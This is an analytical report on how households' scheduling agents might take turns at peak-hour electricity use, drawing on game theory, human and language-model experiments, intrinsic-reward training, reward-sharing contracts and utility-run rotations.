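| Dominant action, low conflict | 0.11 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Dominant action, high conflict | 0.56 | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

In the two games with a dominant action, 20 of the 32 silent pairs took turns, although backward induction rules this out for players who care only about their own earnings. In 11 of these pairs, a player broke the rotation in the last round or two, as a self-interested player would. In the other nine, the rotation lasted to the end, so one player accepted the bad turn in the final round with nothing to gain from it.

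Sibly and colleagues explain this with three types of people. Cooperative players value cooperating for its own sake, self-seeking players imitate them until the game is nearly over, and competitive players refuse to earn less than their partner in any round. In a second experiment, 32 people who could not exchange messages played the high-conflict game with five partners in turn. Of these, 13 behaved like cooperators, 7 like self-seekers and 6 like competitors. Another 32 people could exchange messages, and none of them behaved competitively.

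In all but one of the silent pairs that settled on the dominant action, one player had tried to start a rotation by alternating, but the other hadn't joined in. Alternating regardless of what the partner does is useful because it gives the partner a pattern to fit into. None of the eight strategies with one day's memory can do this, because they react only to the neighbour's action and not to their own. Perera and colleagues therefore leave out one of the most common ways people make the first move.

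Experience also helps people take turns. In a repeated game about sharing a resource, studied by Cason, Lau and Mui (2013) and summarised by Sibly and colleagues, people who had taken turns before were more likely to do so again, and they taught new partners how. In the allocation games of Kuzmics and colleagues, 93% of the two-player observations showed turn-taking, a higher share than among the silent pairs of Sibly and colleagues in the game with no dominant action. The result was the same whether the game ended at random or the prizes shrank over time, the two usual interpretations of δ. But in those games the player with the bad turn still does better than in a clash, so nobody has to make the sacrifice that the household game requires.

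Sibly and colleagues expected turn-taking to be rarer when the bad turn was worse, in line with Lau and Mui's theory. They found 9 pairs taking turns instead of 11, but sixteen pairs per game are far too few to confirm that difference. Even so, a rate above half at p = 0.56 is well above what would be expected from self-interested players in a game with a known end. These rates are probably too high for an agent trained only on its owner's costs, because it has no preference for cooperation.

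### What AI agents do

Language models trained on human text might have absorbed the habit of taking turns. But when Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly, it chose its own preferred option in every round, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Coordination improved significantly when the researchers prompted the model to predict the other player's move before choosing. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that language-model agents carry out randomised strategies unreliably, which would handicap any such agent using Lau and Mui's method.

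In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models coordinated better as the rounds went on. By the end, pairs of Claude 3.5 agents matched almost perfectly, GPT-4o pairs matched moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B pairs were still largely uncoordinated. The coordination score measured whether both agents chose the same option, so a pair that always chose one agent's favourite would score as well as a pair that took turns.

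Agents can also alternate between moves without taking turns with each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten-round games. One was Snowdrift, in which each player wants to hold out while the other cooperates, but both holding out is the worst result. They framed the game in six ways, ran 100 pairs for each combination of model and framing, and didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be.

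In Snowdrift, both agents switched actions every round in 583 of 600 Qwen 2.5 pairs and 526 of 599 Granite 3.3 pairs. But 88% of those Qwen pairs and 80% of those Granite pairs switched in step, cooperating together in one round and holding out together in the next. Two household agents with this habit would share the peak one day and collide at noon the next, paying $650 a day on average, $150 more than if they had never moved. Copying the partner can't explain the pattern, since two agents that start alike and copy each other never change. The models seem to have switched away from their own last action without using their partner's to determine whose turn it was.

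When Lorè and colleagues let each agent send a one-sentence message before each round, switching across all four games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and more pairs settled on mutual cooperation. That raised their earnings, because in these games no arrangement beats both players cooperating every round. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether messages would help agents that need to do different things. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) has the same limitation. Its agents, told to maximise their results over many rounds in games described as not zero-sum, tended to cooperate instead of playing the Nash equilibrium. Those games were about sharing network capacity and limiting output, where both players can cooperate by holding back at the same time.

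Copies of one model struggle when they need to choose different actions. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 one-shot games in which independent copies of a model knew that the others were copies but couldn't communicate. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome, through 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, to 1 for the best joint outcome. The hardest two-player games were those that rewarded choosing different actions. Several open models scored below −0.5 in these games, although they scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching. Knowing that the other player is a copy helps players match, but it may hurt when they need to act differently.

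Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed well above zero even in the games that required different actions. This suggests that the symmetry problem is not a fixed limit of language models, although Sinishaw and colleagues could not separate the models' ability from differences in how the companies serve them. Their games also last only one round, so a pair that chooses different actions solves the first-mover problem without the agent that got the better turn having to give it up later.

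The theory predicts that identical agents without randomness never make different choices, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) demonstrates this. Two language-model agents had ten steps to pick different balls from a table of eight. At temperature 0, the setting at which a model always gives its likeliest answer, no pair completed the task. Telling one agent it was the leader and the other it was the follower did not help. Randomness led the agents to choose different balls on some steps, but it made them worse at a version of the task in which they had to choose the same ball. Predicting the partner's move, which helped GPT-4, fails here because an agent that simulates a copy of itself only reproduces its own reasoning.

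Agents that receive the same information can also crowd together by trying to outguess one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups chose repeatedly between two identical roads that slowed down as they filled. The AI agents avoided the less-crowded road, while people took it. Avoiding the road that was quiet last time makes sense for one driver who expects everyone else to take it, but if all the drivers reason that way, they fill the other road. Household agents that all expect their neighbours to move to the cheap hour could stay at the peak for the same reason.

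Perera and colleagues use reinforcement learning, not language models, so the most relevant test may be in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026). In that test, two to ten agents competed repeatedly for a resource that only one could use at a time. Each learned separately by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The trained agents were often substantially worse at taking turns than agents that acted at random, even though they scored well on the usual measures of fairness.

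Comparing the households' bills can mislead, because two households that share the peak every day pay exactly the same, and the outcome would count as perfectly fair. Random choice is also a poor standard. If each household tossed its own coin every morning, exactly one of them would move on half of days, which looks like decent coordination. But both would move on a quarter of days, and at p = 0.2 each would pay $525 a day on average, more than the $500 each pays when neither ever moves.

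## Does a household gain by giving its agent a bonus for taking turns?

Agents that count only their owners' costs often end up sharing the peak, even when both owners would pay less by alternating. Perera and colleagues try to fix this by adding an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent receives in training but that is not paid in money. A household whose agent learns with the bonus is an adopter, and one whose agent responds only to real costs is a non-adopter.

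The bonus makes simulated agents take turns, but the owner still pays the real bill and bears the real inconvenience. At p = 0.5, the owner gains if δ is above 0.5 and the neighbour's agent reciprocates. If δ is below 0.5, the household that moves first loses.

### How an agent earns the bonus

After each training episode, the agent works out what cooperation cost its owner. For each day it compares the household's actual cost with the cost of its best response to what everyone else did:

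cost of cooperation = current cost − cost of best response.

In the worked example, with p = 0.2, a household that moves while its neighbour stays pays $550. It would have paid $500 by staying, so the cost of cooperation is $50. On a day when the household stays, its choice is the best response, so the cost of cooperation is zero.

The agent can calculate all this from its own load, total demand and the day's price table, which together determine what each possible start time would have cost. It also needs its owner's discomfort rate, but nobody else's.

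Perera and colleagues give the agent the bonus only if it has borne a cost of cooperation, its own cost is below its average so far, and the cost to the rest of the population is below its average too. The agent can't observe the others' discomfort, so this last condition can cover only their electricity. Their algorithm also requires the agent's average cost to have fallen since the last check.

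Suppose the averages start at the level of the shared peak, which is $1,000 per household over two days. The conditions then single out turn-taking:

| Two days in the worked example | Household's cost | Cost of cooperation | Bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither household moves | $1,000 | $0 | No |
| Only the neighbour moves, once | $750 | $0 | No, it never gave way |
| Only this household moves, once | $1,050 | $50 | No, its cost is above average |
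| Both move once, on the same day | $1,300 | $550 | No, its cost is above average |
| Both move once, on different days | $800 | $50 | Yes |

The same pattern earns the bonus at any p between 0 and 1, so an agent gets no bonus for giving way to a neighbour that never gives way in return.

The size of the bonus is

I = Ω × (cost of cooperation) / (the agent's cost for the episode),

where Ω is a large number that the designer chooses. With Ω = 1,500, the setting for two households with one appliance each, turn-taking earns 1,500 × 50/800, or about 94. The agent then trains on 1% of its real cost minus 99% of the bonus, which comes to about −85. Without the bonus its signal would have been 800. Most of that fall comes from the weights, which all but remove the real cost whenever the agent qualifies.

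### What the trained agents did

Perera and colleagues tested this rule on two small cases, with episodes of two days. When each household had one appliance, the agents learned to alternate and the total cost dropped noticeably. When each household had two, the researchers set Ω to 500. Agents without the bonus tended to settle on the worse of the game's two equilibria, and agents with it found the better one more often. The researchers say only that they averaged over a "sufficiently large number of runs", so it is hard to judge how reliable either result is.

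With two appliances each, the good schedule is already an equilibrium of a single day. Once the agents find it, each is playing its best response, so an owner gives up nothing by cooperating and has no reason to leave the schedule. The bonus only helps the agents find it.

When each household has one appliance, backward induction rules out turn-taking in a two-day game whose payoffs are the real costs, so these agents learned to alternate only because of the bonus.

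The bonus may also be temporary, because an agent receives it only when its cost is below its own average. Once the agents alternate in every episode, each episode costs exactly the average. As the algorithm is written, the bonus then stops and the agents train on real costs again, which favour staying put on the second day. Turn-taking could break down and form again, which Perera and colleagues don't discuss. They also don't explain how the agents, which see only the day's price table, could alternate deliberately if both days had the same one.

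### What the simulated populations did

Perera and colleagues add the bonus to their replicator dynamics for the long-run game, with the same three strategies as before (PPP, PPA and APA). When a PPA agent meets an APA agent, each one's average daily cost falls by Ω(1 − δ). This bonus is simpler than the one in the learning runs because it amounts to a single payment of Ω to each agent for being in a turn-taking pair, however much the agent lost by cooperating.

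With a bonus of Ω = 100 and p = 0.5, the populations reached turn-taking at both δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.95. Without the bonus, most runs at δ = 0.51 ended at the shared peak. Perera and colleagues report that cooperation emerged even at extremely low values of δ and that the average cost fell by about 25%. That reduction follows from the joint cost falling from 2 to 1 + p, so it would be 40% at p = 0.2 and 10% at p = 0.8.

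At δ = 0.51, an APA agent's real costs against PPA total about 2 over the whole game, and the bonus subtracts 100. With the bonus, moving first is worthwhile if about 0.5% of the other population answers with PPA, compared with more than 97% on real costs alone.

An agent with such a low threshold will sometimes move first when this leaves its owner worse off. At δ = 0.95, for example, real costs justify moving first only if at least 10% of neighbours reciprocate. If only 5% do and the rest always stay, the trained agent still moves first, and its owner's average cost is 1.012 instead of 1. The loss is small, about $3 a day at the worked example's prices, but it grows as δ falls.

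Perera and colleagues say that the bonus leaves the game's pure equilibria unchanged, which is true when δ is above p. When δ is below p, the bonus makes PPA against APA an equilibrium of the game the agents train on, but it is not an equilibrium for the households that pay the bills. In either case, the bonus does not help an all-PPP population, because an agent that moves first there never meets one that reciprocates.

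They also note that the mixed equilibrium, in which each population contains both PPA and APA, becomes more balanced as Ω grows. This hurts two households running identical software. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the share of APA in that mixture rises from about 12% without the bonus to 44% with Ω = 100. Two APA agents then meet in 19% of pairs, and they collide at noon every day forever. The average real cost rises from 0.97 to 1.16, which is worse than if nobody cooperated. The simulated populations avoid this because their starting mixes differ, but a real product would need a way out of collisions, such as Lau and Mui's randomising rule.

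### What the owner pays

The bonus does not change the owners' real average costs under turn-taking, which are (1 + p)/(1 + δ) for the first mover and δ times that for its neighbour. The table shows these costs at p = 0.5 and what happens if the neighbour never takes its turn. Without cooperation, each household pays 1.

| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.51 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover, neighbour takes turns | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
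| Neighbour, taking turns | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| First mover, neighbour never moves | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Neighbour, never moving | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

At δ = 0.51, the headline case for the bonus, the two households together save 25%, but nearly all the saving goes to the neighbour. At the worked example's prices, with the discomfort rate raised to $37.50 so that p is 0.5, the first mover pays an average of $498 a day instead of $500, while the neighbour pays $377. At δ = 0.95, the first mover pays $442 and the neighbour $433, a split most people would probably accept.

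A neighbour that never moves loses nothing on the first day and 1 on every later day, an average loss of δ. Taking turns gives it an average loss of δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ), which is lower only if δ is above p. If δ is below p, a non-adopter does better by always staying at its preferred time, and the adopter's owner gets nothing back for the p lost on the first day.

If both households adopt the bonus and δ is below p, their agents take turns, because the bonus outweighs the real costs. The household that moves first pays more than it would at the shared peak. At δ = 0.3, its average cost is $538 a day instead of $500, while its neighbour pays $337. The average cost across the two households is still lower than at the shared peak, by 25% of the congestion cost, so a chart of average costs would not show the first household's loss.

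A δ below p is probably rare between neighbours who play every day, but a washing machine run once a week has a δ of about 0.70, which would be below the threshold for an owner with p = 0.8.

### Are adopters penalised?

Perera and colleagues call an agent entry-resilient if a household that adopts it alone is no worse off against non-adopters. To test this, they gave one population the bonus and ran the other on real costs. Non-adopters gained more when δ was low, because adopters were more likely to start with Away, but both groups paid less than in the baseline without cooperation. They conclude that adopters are "not structurally penalized".

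For δ above p, the cost table supports the claim that a household gains by giving its agent a bonus for taking turns, though at δ = 0.51 the gain is less than 1% of the congestion cost. The table also supports this claim when the household faces a population of pure PPP. Because the bonus is conditional, an agent that never meets a reciprocating neighbour learns to stay, and its owner loses only what the agent's experiments cost during training.

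The claim fails for δ below p. A non-adopter then pays less with PPP than with APA whatever the adopter does, so non-adopters eventually stop moving first. Once they do, an adopter pays 1 if it also stays and more than 1 if it keeps moving first. Non-adopters adjust slowly, though, so a simulation that stopped while some of them were still moving first could show lower costs for adopters. At δ = 0.3, against adopters that all play APA, the advantage of PPP over PPA is only 0.05 a day.

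Perera and colleagues go further and argue that adopting is advantageous whether or not the other household adopts. Their comparison is with a world where nobody adopts. A household deciding whether to buy the software should instead compare adopting with staying out, given what its neighbour does. Suppose that two adopters are equally likely to get either role and never collide, and that a non-adopter takes turns when it pays to. The household's average cost at p = 0.5 is then:

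| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt, δ = 0.51** | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| **Don't adopt, δ = 0.51** | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| **Adopt, δ = 0.95** | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| **Don't adopt, δ = 0.95** | 0.73 | 1.00 |

A household gains by adopting the bonus only if its neighbour doesn't. The households now face the first-mover problem when they choose their software, since each would like the other to buy the agent that gives way first. At δ = 0.95, staying out saves a household only about $5 a day if its neighbour adopts and costs it about $58 a day if the neighbour doesn't, which is a reasonable case for adopting early. At δ = 0.51, the figures are about $61 and $2, and waiting looks much more attractive.

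The bonus is easiest to defend when the agents are patient, because turn-taking and sharing the peak are then both equilibria for the owners, and the bonus steers the agents towards the one both owners prefer. But Perera and colleagues present it mainly as a remedy for impatient agents (low δ), where it leads the agent to act against its own household's interests.

### Delegation as a commitment

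An agent that will certainly repay a favour can obtain favours that its owner couldn't, so acting against the owner's momentary interest isn't always a defect. Suppose p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, so that no arrangement works between two households that follow their real costs. An adopter's agent could promise to move for two days in return for every day its neighbour moves. The neighbour's average cost would be 0.96, slightly less than 1, so accepting is worthwhile. The adopter's average cost would be 0.54.

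This example is calculated from the cost table, and the agents in the simulations don't behave this way. They move first and repay one day with one day. The promise also works only if the owner can't break it. Once the neighbour has moved, the adopter faces two bad days. Its average cost from then on is 1.35 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it switches the agent off, so the neighbour has to believe that the agent will stay on.

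An experiment on delegation offers some support for the idea. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six people contributed to a common account over ten rounds. If a group contributed less than half of its combined funds, everyone in it had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had kept.

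| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people picked from a list | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people customised | 7 of 8 |
| People mixed with agents from successful groups | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating works as a commitment device, because someone who has handed over the decisions can't give in to temptation or retaliate in anger halfway through. There were so few groups that the difference between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 could easily be chance. Individual payoffs also varied more in all three treatments with agents, and the bonus similarly raises the total gain but divides it unevenly.

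The agents that people customised wouldn't do well against a selfish neighbour. About 41% were compensatory, contributing more when the others contributed too little, and only about 10% reciprocated. Compensation makes sense when a group has to reach a target, but in the household game a neighbour could exploit it by always staying.

### Sharing real costs instead

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, object to intrinsic rewards in general because designers often don't explain where the extra reward comes from. A self-interested household may therefore have no good reason to adopt them. Willis and colleagues propose that the players sign a contract to give each other a fixed share of their real rewards. Each agent then has a reason to improve the other's result, because its own household receives part of the reward.

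A game's self-interest level measures how much reward sharing it needs. It is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is still a dominant strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, a player who keeps three quarters of its rewards gains ¾ by defecting and ¾ by cooperating, from its quarter of the other's 3. It is indifferent, so the self-interest level is ¾, and if the players keep any less, both cooperate. This reward-sharing contract works in a single round, so it doesn't depend on how much the players value future rounds.

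The household game falls outside their definition of a social dilemma, because both households moving is worse than both staying. No amount of sharing makes Away dominant, but it can make moving worthwhile when the neighbour stays. Suppose each household keeps a share s of its cost and passes the rest to the other. A household that moves alone pays s(1 + p), against 1 at the shared peak, so it moves if s is at most 1/(1 + p). It will therefore move while keeping up to about 83% of its cost at p = 0.2, or 67% at p = 0.5. If each keeps half, they split the cost of the cheapest schedule equally without taking turns, at $400 each in the worked example, but they still have to settle who moves.

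The contract must cover discomfort as well as electricity. If the households shared only their electricity bills, moving would still save the mover a congestion cost of 1 and cost it 1 + p, as before. Covering discomfort would require each household to report its own inconvenience, which it would be tempted to exaggerate. The scheme in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) doesn't need these reports. A player pays another not to deviate, up to the most it could lose if the other did. The payer needs to know only its own loss, and the other player accepts if the payment covers what it would gain by deviating. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adds enforcement among language-model agents, which negotiate before play starts and then have the promised transfers made automatically.

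Reward sharing also works with agents that learn by trial and error. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents without sharing and then gradually raised the share they exchanged. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip a patch. The group's average score was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when it kept 29%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents clean a river, the group did best when each agent kept 25%. One agent only cleaned and received a share of the others' rewards. A household that always moves its load and receives compensation would be in the same position.

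In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total. Willis and colleagues found that the group did best in that game when one player defected, so it didn't meet their definition of a dilemma either. The household game is similar because its best outcome needs one household to stay, so sharing may not work as well there as in the first two games. Willis and colleagues did only five training runs for each setting.

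Willis and colleagues describe earlier research in which an intrinsic bonus proportional to the group's average result helped agents in the Stag Hunt. In that game, both players do best if both cooperate, but acting alone is safer. Households with a high δ face much the same choice between turn-taking and the shared peak.

### How non-adopters might respond

Agents that always cooperate can discourage others from cooperating. Suppose a supplier gives some homes agents that always move, and households meet in random pairs for a single day. If p is between 0 and 1, staying is still the better choice for every other household, however many of these agents there are.

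If p is below 0, homes that always move lead the others to move less often. For the pair of chargers with p = −0.2, each household moves on 10% of days in the equilibrium where both choose at random. If 5% of homes always move, the others move on about 5% of days, and once more than 10% always move, the others never move. Agents that always stay lead the others to move more often. If half the homes have them, the rest move on 20% of days instead of 10%.

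*The art of compensation* models a similar response in the game with a collective target. When the risk of disaster is high, highly cooperative artificial agents make the adaptive players cooperate less. According to Terrucha and colleagues, the adaptive players compensate when the artificial agents do too little, and contribute less when the others cooperate. A bonus that depends on reciprocity guards against this drop in cooperation better than a rule of always giving way.

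Experiments with people suggest that reciprocity encourages cooperation. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, 2,118 people played with preprogrammed partners. Compared with people whose partner chose at random, those whose partner copied their last move had about four times the odds of cooperating, and those whose partner always cooperated had 2.6 times the odds. This favours mirror strategies such as APA, provided the neighbour can tell that somebody is mirroring.

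*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) gave people feedback closer to what a household gets, showing them only anonymous group totals. Average contributions fell from roughly 40–50 tokens to 30–40 over ten rounds, and it made little difference whether the group's bot always contributed, contributed conditionally or never contributed. People in a larger group may not notice that one member is reciprocating, whereas each of two households can work out from the total what its neighbour did.

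Households also choose which agent to buy, and they may not choose a cooperative one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a study in which people selected agents based on their past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A scheduler that accepts its neighbour's favours and never returns them isn't dishonest in that sense, but a company could truthfully advertise that such a scheduler saves its owner more than one that takes turns when δ is below p.

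## Does turn-taking survive many households, private preferences and imperfect observation?

With two neighbours, each agent can tell from total demand whether the other household moved its load. On a street of ten homes, an agent can't tell from the total which households moved theirs. However, the rotation can become easier to sustain as more households join.

### One household moves and the rest benefit

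Perera and colleagues analyse only two players, so this report extends their cost table to N identical households that like to run a 5-kilowatt appliance at the same time. The price is assumed to double only if all of them do, which puts the threshold at 45 kilowatts for ten households. If one household moves, it pays 1 + p and the others pay no congestion cost. As with two households, nobody moves on a single day if p is above 0. But the shared peak costs the group N a day, so a single move benefits the group whenever p is below N − 1. With ten households, the dilemma therefore exists for p between 0 and 9.

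If the households rotate, the one due to move pays 1 + p today, nothing for the next N − 1 days, and 1 + p again when its turn returns. These costs add up to (1 + p)/(1 − δᴺ). If it refuses and everybody then stays at the peak for ever, it pays 1/(1 − δ). Taking the turn is at least as good when

p ≤ δ + δ² + … + δᴺ⁻¹.

For two households, this condition is p ≤ δ. Each extra household adds a term to the right-hand side, because each bad day is then followed by one more good day. The table shows the lowest δ that sustains the rotation.

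| p | 2 households | 3 households | 10 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | impossible | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 5 | impossible | impossible | 0.88 |

Two owners of 2.5-kilowatt dryers with p = 1.4 should run them together, but three would do better to take turns. In the worked example with p = 0.2, ten very patient households would each pay an average of $280 a day, compared with $400 each for two households and $500 each at the shared peak.

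Starting the rotation is harder. Suppose each agent moves at random, and a household that moves alone takes the next free place in the order. With ten households, the chance that exactly one moves on the first day is highest, at 39%, when each moves with probability one in ten. Filling all the places takes about 22 days on average even if every agent uses the best probability each day, and a self-interested agent would move less often. The order also has to change when a household leaves, which happens every six months on average if ten households each stay for five years.

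The benefit of having more households also depends on only one of them having to move each day. On the street of ten where the price doubles above 25 kilowatts, five homes have to move each day, so two groups of five would alternate and the condition is again δ ≥ p. In general, if m of N households have to move, the formula uses the number of groups, N/m, in place of N. The share of households that must move each day therefore matters more than the number of households.

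### A rotation run by the utility

Song and colleagues design a rotation for this general case. The utility in their model uses critical-peak pricing, which raises the peak-hour price sharply when demand passes a threshold, from $0.10 to $0.80 per kilowatt-hour in their simulations. The utility sets the threshold according to how far it wants to cut the peak, and m is the smallest number of households that must shift load to keep the price low. Each simulated household can shift 40% of its load. If that also holds in the peak hour, cutting the peak by 10% requires a quarter of the households to shift every day.

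A control centre assigns each household a burden, g, which is the discounted share of days on which that household still has to shift. Each day, the centre picks the m households with the largest burdens to shift. If a household shifts today, its burden from tomorrow is (g − (1 − δ))/δ. If it rests, its burden becomes g/δ, which raises its priority for being picked. If the high price ever occurs, every household permanently returns to the one-shot outcome.

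For two identical households with equal burdens and δ = 0.9, the first eight days follow the Thue–Morse sequence, A B B A B A A B. The control centre can produce this order because it stores exact burdens.

With 200 households and δ = 0.995, the rotation cost 40% less than the one-shot outcome when the households were identical and 50% less when they were of three different types. It cost 28% and 40% less, respectively, than a joint plan in which obedient households repeat the same schedule every day.

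The rotation's margin over the joint plan probably depends on how the model treats discomfort. Any departure from a household's routine incurs a fixed discomfort cost, so a plan that asks every household to shift a little imposes that cost on all of them, while the rotation imposes it on only m. If small shifts caused almost no discomfort, as in the model of Jacquot and colleagues, spreading the load over everyone could well have a lower total cost. By Song and colleagues' theorem, a fixed group of m identical households that shifted every day would match the rotation's total cost, though that group would carry the whole burden.

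The control centre has to rely on each household to report its lowest possible cost and its cost when it shifts. When Song and colleagues added random errors to these reports, the total cost rose by less than 2%, but random errors are a weaker test than deliberate exaggeration. The proof that households have no reason to cheat applies to following the schedule and doesn't cover honest reporting. A household that overstates its discomfort could get fewer turns at shifting, since the utility minimises the total cost implied by the reports.

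### A bound that leaves out discomfort

How patient do the households have to be? Song and colleagues state that they can reach every efficient split of the burden that leaves nobody worse off than the one-shot outcome if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(N − m + 1).

For 200 households with one moving each day, this bound is 0.995, the value in their simulations. For two households it is 0.5, however much they dislike moving. That can't be right, because no arrangement between two households works when δ is below p. At p = 0.8 and δ = 0.6, for example, δ is above the bound, yet cooperation is impossible. Their model includes this case, because it assumes that discomfort is neither very low nor very high, which for two identical households means 0 < p < 1.

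The error is in the proof's treatment of the household that rests. With one move a day, the two burdens sum to 1. A household with burden g pays g(1 + p) on average and will accept at most 1, so its burden can't exceed 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.8 that limit is 0.56, so each burden must lie between 0.44 and 0.56.

One of the two households rests on the first day, and its burden from the second day on is g/δ. With δ = 0.6, this exceeds the limit, although the proof takes it as obvious that it does not. Even if the resting household starts with the smallest allowed burden, 0.44, dividing by 0.6 raises it to 0.74. The household would then expect to pay 1.33 a day on average, while staying at the peak costs 1, so its agent would refuse to move when its turn came.

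The resting household's burden can therefore be at most δ/(1 + p). When both burdens are one half, this gives δ ≥ (1 + p)/2, the same condition as for reaching any efficient split without a shared signal. At p = 0.8, δ must be at least 0.9, whereas plain alternation requires only 0.8.

With more than two households, some splits cannot be sustained at any δ below 1. Suppose three owners of dryers with p = 1.4 need one move a day, and the plan has two of them pay 1 on average and the third 0.4. On the first day, at least one of the first two rests and pays nothing, so its average from the second day on would have to be above 1. This matters in practice because the utility's optimisation picks a corner of the set of acceptable splits, such as this one. A designer would do better to ask for equal burdens.

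When burdens are equal, the bound is often much stricter than necessary. With ten households, one move a day and p = 0.2, it requires δ of at least 0.9, while the simple rotation works with δ as low as 0.17. The simulated savings also seem safe, as long as the burdens are fairly even. With four groups and δ = 0.995, a rotation holds for p up to 2.97, and above p = 3 it wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Groups of a thousand

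Bahrami and Wong tested a rotation with 2,100 simulated households, using load and price data from Ontario. The utility divides the households at random into M groups, and one group shifts its load each day. Each agent sets its household's discomfort setting to zero on its group's day and so high on other days that no load moves. All the agents then play the ordinary one-shot game with these settings.

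| | Cut in the peak |
|---|---|
| One-shot game with real discomfort | about 4% |
| Seven groups | about 10% |
| Five groups | about 15% |
| Two groups | about 20% |

A household's average cost was 20% below the one-shot level with two groups and 8% below it with seven. These savings are smaller than those Song and colleagues reported, perhaps because the price here rises smoothly with demand instead of jumping eightfold.

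With two groups, cooperation needed δ of at least 0.88, which is below the 0.949 that Bahrami and Wong estimate for real users. The threshold rose with the number of groups. They attribute this to users taking part more often when there are more groups, but under their schedule each user takes part once every M days, which is less often.

A better explanation is that each group's move brings less relief. Suppose the relief on any day is proportional to the number of households that shift. Let D be the discomfort of moving and B the value to one household of a day on which everybody shifts. Each household is too small to affect the price, so by moving it gives up D today in return for B/M on each later day. Its agent will move if

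D ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δᴹ)/M.

The fraction is the average of the first M powers of δ. At δ = 0.88 it is 0.83 with two groups and 0.62 with seven, so a household has to be more patient when there are more groups. In the rotation with a price threshold, adding households helps because a single move brings full relief however many households there are.

### When the agents see only the total

Both designs punish every household when one breaks the plan. Total demand shows that a household failed to move its load, but often not which one. If one home in ten is due to move its load and demand is 5 kilowatts too high, that home is probably responsible. If five are due, any of them could be responsible, and so could a home that wasn't due but had a guest charging an electric car.

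Honest exceptions are a bigger problem. Suppose 50 of 200 households are due to move each day, and each has a 1% chance of having a good reason to stay, such as a sick child or an early flight. At least one will then stay on about 40% of days. If the plan has no slack, the price jumps on those days, and cooperation under a rule that punishes forever lasts about two and a half days on average.

Bahrami and Wong suggest that households tolerate some excess demand before they punish anyone. This prevents false alarms, but it also hides real cheating. With two groups, 1,050 households are due to shift their load each day, so one refusal is about 0.1% of the load that the group should shift. In their simulation of punishment, Bahrami and Wong avoid the problem by assuming that everybody can detect any deviation.

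A rough calculation shows how weak the deterrent becomes. Suppose 5% of the households due to move on any day, 52 or 53 on average, have an honest reason to stay. If the agents punish only when 76 or more stay, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,000 days. A household that never moves raises the chance of an alarm on its day from about 0.10% to about 0.15%.

At the worked example's prices, with p = 0.2, cooperation saves each household $100 a day. False alarms end cooperation after 1,000 days on average, so it is worth at most $100,000 to a household. Refusing to move adds a 0.05% chance of losing that, which costs at most about $50, but it saves $300 because the price stays low anyway. The household's agent therefore won't move, however patient it is.

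Forgiveness weakens the threat further. With the week of punishment that Bahrami and Wong consider enough, an alarm would cost a household $700 instead of $100,000, and the expected loss from one refusal would be about 35 cents. A week is long enough only if every refusal leads to punishment. A looser tolerance doesn't help either, because an alarm at 200 exceptions would be much better evidence of cheating but would almost never go off.

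### Judging a month instead of a day

Under a review strategy, the agents count missed turns over a longer period and punish for a while only if the count exceeds a limit. *Incentive-compatible demand-side management for smart grids based on review strategies* (Xu and van der Schaar, 2015) applies the idea to households that overuse power at peak hours because everybody shares the extra cost.

Two neighbours who alternate days each have 15 turns a month to move their load. If each has a 5% chance of an honest exception on any turn, and the agents punish a household that misses four or more turns in a month, an honest household fails the review in about one month in 200, while one that never moves its load always fails. If the agents instead punished the first missed turn forever, the neighbours would stop cooperating after about 20 days on average.

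The weakness of this limit is that a household without any real emergencies can skip three turns a month, or 20% of them, without being punished. With a review every 150 turns, a limit of 15 missed turns protects honest households about equally well and reduces the share that can be skipped to 10%. But 150 turns take 300 days, so punishment is far off for most of that time, and a household that has already missed too many turns has no reason to shift its load until the next review period starts.

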